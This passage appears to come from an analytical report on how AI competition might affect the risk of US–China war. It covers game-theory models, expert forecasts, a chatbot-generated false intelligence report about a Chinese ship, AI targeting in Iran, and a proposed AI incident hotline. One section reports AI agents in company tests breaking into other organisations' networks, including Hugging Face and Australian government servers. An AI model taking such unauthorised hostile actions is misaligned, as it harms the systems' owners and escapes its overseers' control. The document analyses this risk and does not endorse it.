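AI Frontiers doubts that these experiments matter much for war because it expects leaders to make nuclear decisions themselves. Leaders probably will make the final decision, but Jensen and colleagues point out that staff prepare the options first, and a model that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal. The experiments are therefore useful for deciding how far to trust AI advice in a crisis. They are much less useful for judging whether competition over AI makes a crisis more likely, because none of these later games is about an AI race.

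### Root's models of the race

Root models the race itself as a game between the United States and China. In the first version, they play a prisoner's dilemma once. Economic growth would be highest if both cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other, since neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

Under MAIM, by contrast, the threat of sabotage is supposed to be enough to deter rivals. If players play a game only once, a threat has no time to work.

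Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible. Each makes competition more attractive and the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, which usually makes cooperation easier. A simple example, with numbers that are not Root's, shows how AGI could undo that benefit.

Suppose each state gets 3 points a year if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In a single year, sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does. Now suppose the game goes on indefinitely, each year's points are worth 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, and a state never cooperates again once its rival has sabotaged it. Permanent cooperation is then worth 30 points. Sabotage brings 4 in the first year and 1 a year after that, which is worth 13 in total, so both states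 cooperate.

But a state that could gain a decisive advantage by cheating would not have to fear punishment. If it then received a payoff of 4 every year, cheating would be worth 40. A state would cheat if it put the chance of gaining that advantage above about 63 percent. Cooperation therefore depends on neither state believing too strongly that cheating once would give it a permanent lead.

In the last version, Root adds the cumulative risks that can make cooperation possible, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others. In the one-year example, suppose that sabotage by either side exposes both to a disaster that lowers each side's expected payoff by 2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. If the rival sabotages, sabotage is still the better reply, because it yields −1 and cooperating yields −2. This is the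 trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

Models like these are useful for finding out which beliefs matter, but not for estimating how likely war is, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. The belief that matters here is that AI poses shared dangers, which also divided the players in Two Moonshots. Mutual sabotage in the models also does not necessarily mean war.

### Expert estimates and probability forecasts

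Some experts have tried to judge the likelihood of war directly. In a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND considered six ways AI could cause a major war and concluded that AI probably won't cause one. This is broadly consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that preventive war over AGI is unlikely. But "probably won't" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, which governments would have reason to treat very differently.

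Delaney's estimates are more precise and, unusually, are about the AI race specifically. They imply about a 17 percent chance of a Chinese attack without an American retreat.

Forecasts of war in general vary widely. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 1 percent. In the Atlantic Council's survey of strategists for 2025, about 40 percent expected a world war within ten years.

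The two results are hard to compare. The Atlantic Council's figure is the share of strategists who expected a war, not their estimate of its probability. If every strategist's estimate rose from 45 to 55 percent, the share would rise from zero to 100 percent. A world war could also stay below the threshold of 10 million nuclear deaths.

The Doomsday Clock shows how close the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists thinks humanity is to catastrophe, but it doesn't give a probability. In 2026 the Bulletin moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and AI Frontiers attributes the move partly to fears about AI in nuclear decisions. The clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight after the Cuban missile crisis.

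Events will do little to show which forecasters are right. The superforecasters gave a 99 percent chance that there would be no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and the experts gave 95 percent, so if none happens, that will be hardly any reason to trust one group over the other. A forecaster's record on elections or economic growth helps somewhat, but skill at those forecasts may not carry over to events that almost never happen.

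These general forecasts also don't show how much of the risk comes from AI. A forecaster who gives a 5 percent chance of nuclear catastrophe may have factored in the AI race, or may have thought only about Ukraine and Taiwan. Researchers could instead ask for one forecast assuming the United States and China agree to limit the race, and another assuming they don't.

Suppose forecasters put the chance of war between two countries at 2 percent with an AI arms agreement and 6 percent without one. The agreement may not account for all of that two-thirds reduction, because the countries are more likely to reach an agreement if their relations are already good, and good relations make war less likely anyway. To isolate the effect of the race, forecasters would have to imagine two worlds with the same level of hostility, one with a race and one without. Statistical studies of past arms races have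 the same problem.

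## Incidents and wars in which AI has already figured

No state has gone to war over AI, but armies were using it in several wars by late 2026. In one case, an AI error brought American troops close to boarding a Chinese ship.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported on 18 September that the claim was false and had come from an AI chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

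In CNN's account, as retold in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report, and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to trusting reports in this standard format, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, so the format probably made the chatbot's answer look like verified intelligence.

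The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely, found the error and stopped the operation.

CNN's account rests on four unnamed people. One called the report "entirely false", and one said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story, and an official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News (*3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*)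 notes that their letter relies on press reports and adds no independent confirmation.

Four sources are reasonable evidence that the incident happened, but "almost started a war" is probably too strong. In 1993 American officials were convinced another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found nothing. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, because intelligence officers had picked the wrong building. China was furious both times but did not fight. A boarding in 2026 could have gone worse, especially if the crew had resisted, but the two governments would still have had several chances to stop before a war.

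The earlier mistakes also show that intelligence services make this kind of error without AI. AI mainly lets them produce convincing reports faster, and so produce more of them. If analysts wrote 1,000 reports a year, 1 percent contained a dangerous error, and reviewers caught 95 percent of those errors, one would get through every two years. If AI let the same analysts write 5,000 reports a year with the same error rate, five would get through every two years. Reviewers with five times as much to read would probably also catch a smaller share. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

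Officials could catch the error partly because ships are slow and a boarding takes time to prepare. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that faster AI alerts in places such as the Taiwan Strait could leave governments less time to interpret what they see and consult each other.

### How much the race explains the mistake

The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 made speed a goal. When Pete Hegseth announced it, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" so that the United States would lead in military AI. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the accompanying memo ordered the department to give about three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading American models, at every level of classification. In August, a defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had recently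 integrated a new version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The newspaper also reports that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside the administration and elsewhere answered, "What about China?", because they feared losing an American lead that they estimated at about six months.

Intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. Different parts of the government also use different AI tools, with no common standard for checking their output. The three senators make the same criticism and say the Pentagon has treated safeguards as obstacles to adoption.

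This makes competition with China a plausible cause of the weak checks, but a less convincing explanation for what the analyst did. Office workers everywhere use chatbots to save time, without any rival in mind, and the analyst may not have used a tool that the strategy supplied. The United States was also fighting a war partly over Iran's nuclear programme, so a report of nuclear components on a nearby ship would have seemed urgent and believable. The inspectors general could test these explanations by finding out where the chatbot came from and whether anyone had dropped a rule requiring someone to check the report before it went out.

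### When AI agents break into foreign systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running its own code. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' networks during tests. The largest known case was in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

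In September, on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argues in *US v China* (2026), a Straits Times opinion piece, that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems taking hostile actions without a political decision.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, compares the companies' tests to a guided missile that veers off course after people fire it. He thinks the Chinese ship deserves far more attention than fears of rogue AI, because the error happened under direct human supervision and involved two nuclear powers. His complaint about priorities is fair, but intrusions have a danger that the ship case lacked, because a company learns that its agent has entered a foreign network only after the fact. American officials could cancel the boarding before anything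 happened to the ship.

Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by the US government, but China would have much more. Even if Chinese investigators traced an intrusion to an American company's servers, they would not know from that alone whether the cause was a faulty test, a customer misusing the model or an intelligence agency using the company as cover. A claim that it was an accident would not rule out espionage, because a spy would say the same.

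Suppose China traces ten sophisticated intrusions to American servers, and nine are espionage and one is an accident in a company's test. If Washington called all ten accidents, the claim would be true 10 percent of the time. If it also handed over records of the test, and spies could produce equally convincing records for one of their nine operations, a claim backed by records would be true half the time. Sharing records would help, but a Chinese official could still reasonably doubt the explanation.

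States have tolerated a great deal of hacking without using force. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personal records of more than 20 million people from its government personnel agency. It did not respond with military force. An accidental intrusion would be more likely to cause a crisis if:

- it damaged or shut down something, instead of only reading data;
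- it reached a military command network, particularly one connected to nuclear weapons;
- it came during a confrontation, when the victim already feared an attack;
- it became public before the two governments had talked.

An intrusion into a Chinese AI laboratory would be especially easy to misread. Supporters of MAIM expect rivals to sabotage each other's AI projects, and cyberattacks are the mildest step on Delaney's ladder. A Chinese government that also expected this could mistake an American company's runaway test for the start of a sabotage campaign and respond with a cyberattack of its own. The United States would then see a deliberate attack on one of its companies and might not know what had provoked it.

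### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

In Ukraine, each army keeps changing how it uses drones because the other keeps finding ways to stop them. When jamming cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and to software that keeps a drone on its target after it loses the signal. Estimates of either army's strength therefore go out of date quickly, which adds to the problem of private information. But foreign governments can see how well these weapons work in combat, though they learn less about how the same weapons would perform over the open water around Taiwan.

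Drone technology has also spread from one war to another. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones from 2022, Russia began making its own, and the United States has since built a copy. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Armed groups have also learned to use drones. Drug cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that such groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not AI.

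US forces used AI to help hit thousands of targets in the war with Iran. In February an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed almost 200 children and adults. CNN found that commanders had ignored a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. In a letter, Democratic US senators cited press reports that an AI targeting system had relied on the old data.

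Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on terrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*). If he is right, the shortage of people able to check targets began long before the current race. AI then made it possible to strike far more targets than the remaining specialists could check.

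Data centres have also come under attack. In March 2026 Amazon said that drones had damaged its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, while Iran was retaliating against American allies across the region. These were commercial cloud sites, and the war had already started. The attacks suggest that a state at war will treat data centres as targets, but they are weak evidence that a state at peace would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme.

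Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to bring the country under its control, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran mainly over its nuclear programme, missiles and government. AI caused neither war, but it has changed the speed and cost of the fighting and the number of targets an army can hit. Its effect on the likelihood of the next war is indirect and depends on what governments learn from these two. Chinese leaders could conclude from Ukraine that cheap drones would inflict heavy losses on a force invading Taiwan, or that they should attack before Taiwan has enough drones. American leaders could conclude from the first weeks in Iran that AI is very good at finding targets, or from the following months that finding targets well does not end a war.

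### Whether smaller wars draw in the great powers

The world had 61 active armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Kempkey and colleagues study how wars outside the great powers could lead to war between those powers. One of their models multiplies the number of such wars by the share in which great powers back opposing sides, the share of those that begin to escalate, and the share in which attempts to de-escalate fail.

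The model contains no estimates of these numbers, but invented ones can show how it works. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars in a year. Great powers take opposing sides in 10 percent of them, 5 percent of those begin to escalate, and governments defuse 98 percent of the escalations. The risk of a great-power war is then 0.6 percent a year (60 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02). If AI left leaders less time to talk and they defused only 96 percent, the risk would double, even with the same number of smaller wars.

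The war in Iran already has some of these features. American politicians have pressed Trump to confront Xi over reports that China gave Iran intelligence for attacks on US troops, and Trump said in September that he and Xi had talked about Iran, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The false report about the ship shows how a smaller war can produce a dangerous incident between the great powers. If American officials expect China to help Iran, they will more readily believe a false report of it. But the two governments kept talking, and Xi made a state visit to Washington during the war.

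Kempkey and colleagues think smaller wars are likely to speed up the race for military AI. They are less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, because that depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders. They stress that they judge only the direction of each effect, not its size. Several of the routes to war they describe depend on AI spreading to more countries and armed groups, so adding these routes together could count the same danger twice. The wars' effect on the race may be modest, since the United States and China would have strong reasons to buy military AI even if both wars ended.

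### The US–China channel for AI incidents

Before Xi's visit in September 2026, American and Chinese economic officials met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House then announced that the two countries had agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. Chinese state media confirmed the agreement and called the channel a hotline (UNN, *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"*). The White House announcement did not define "incident".

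Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the wider AI dialogue (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026)). The oral understanding on human control that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November also rules out AI that is "autonomous for major military actions", in Bessent's words (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Trump said some minimal safeguards would be good, but when a reporter asked what they might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). Kitsch Liao told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, officials will find it hard to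 decide which events deserve a call.

Earlier hotlines give some idea of what the channel could do. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft were only going to investigate. A channel works well when one side knows that its action is harmless and the other might think otherwise.

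A call or warning between states does not help if nobody answers it or it doesn't reach the people who need it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the warning never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the case used to authorise a nuclear launch.

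An AI channel would also be hard to use because governments may not know that AI caused an incident. American officials who believed the report about the Chinese ship would have had no reason to call Beijing about an AI error, and they were unlikely to warn China before a surprise boarding. The channel could have helped only afterwards, to explain the mistake. After an intrusion, the company whose AI was responsible may take time to find out. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the company identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the target had been Chinese, the US government could have spent that week sincerely denying American involvement, and then had to admit that it was wrong.

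The channel would therefore be more useful if American and Chinese companies had to report such accidents to their governments within hours, and if the governments routinely told each other about minor ones. Washington and Moscow have exchanged notices of missile tests through dedicated centres since the late 1980s, so staff on both sides get practice before a crisis. Regular reports of minor AI accidents would also give Chinese officials a record to check against their own evidence. If Washington had admitted a dozen minor intrusions and the details had proved correct each time, its explanation of a serious one would be easier to believe.
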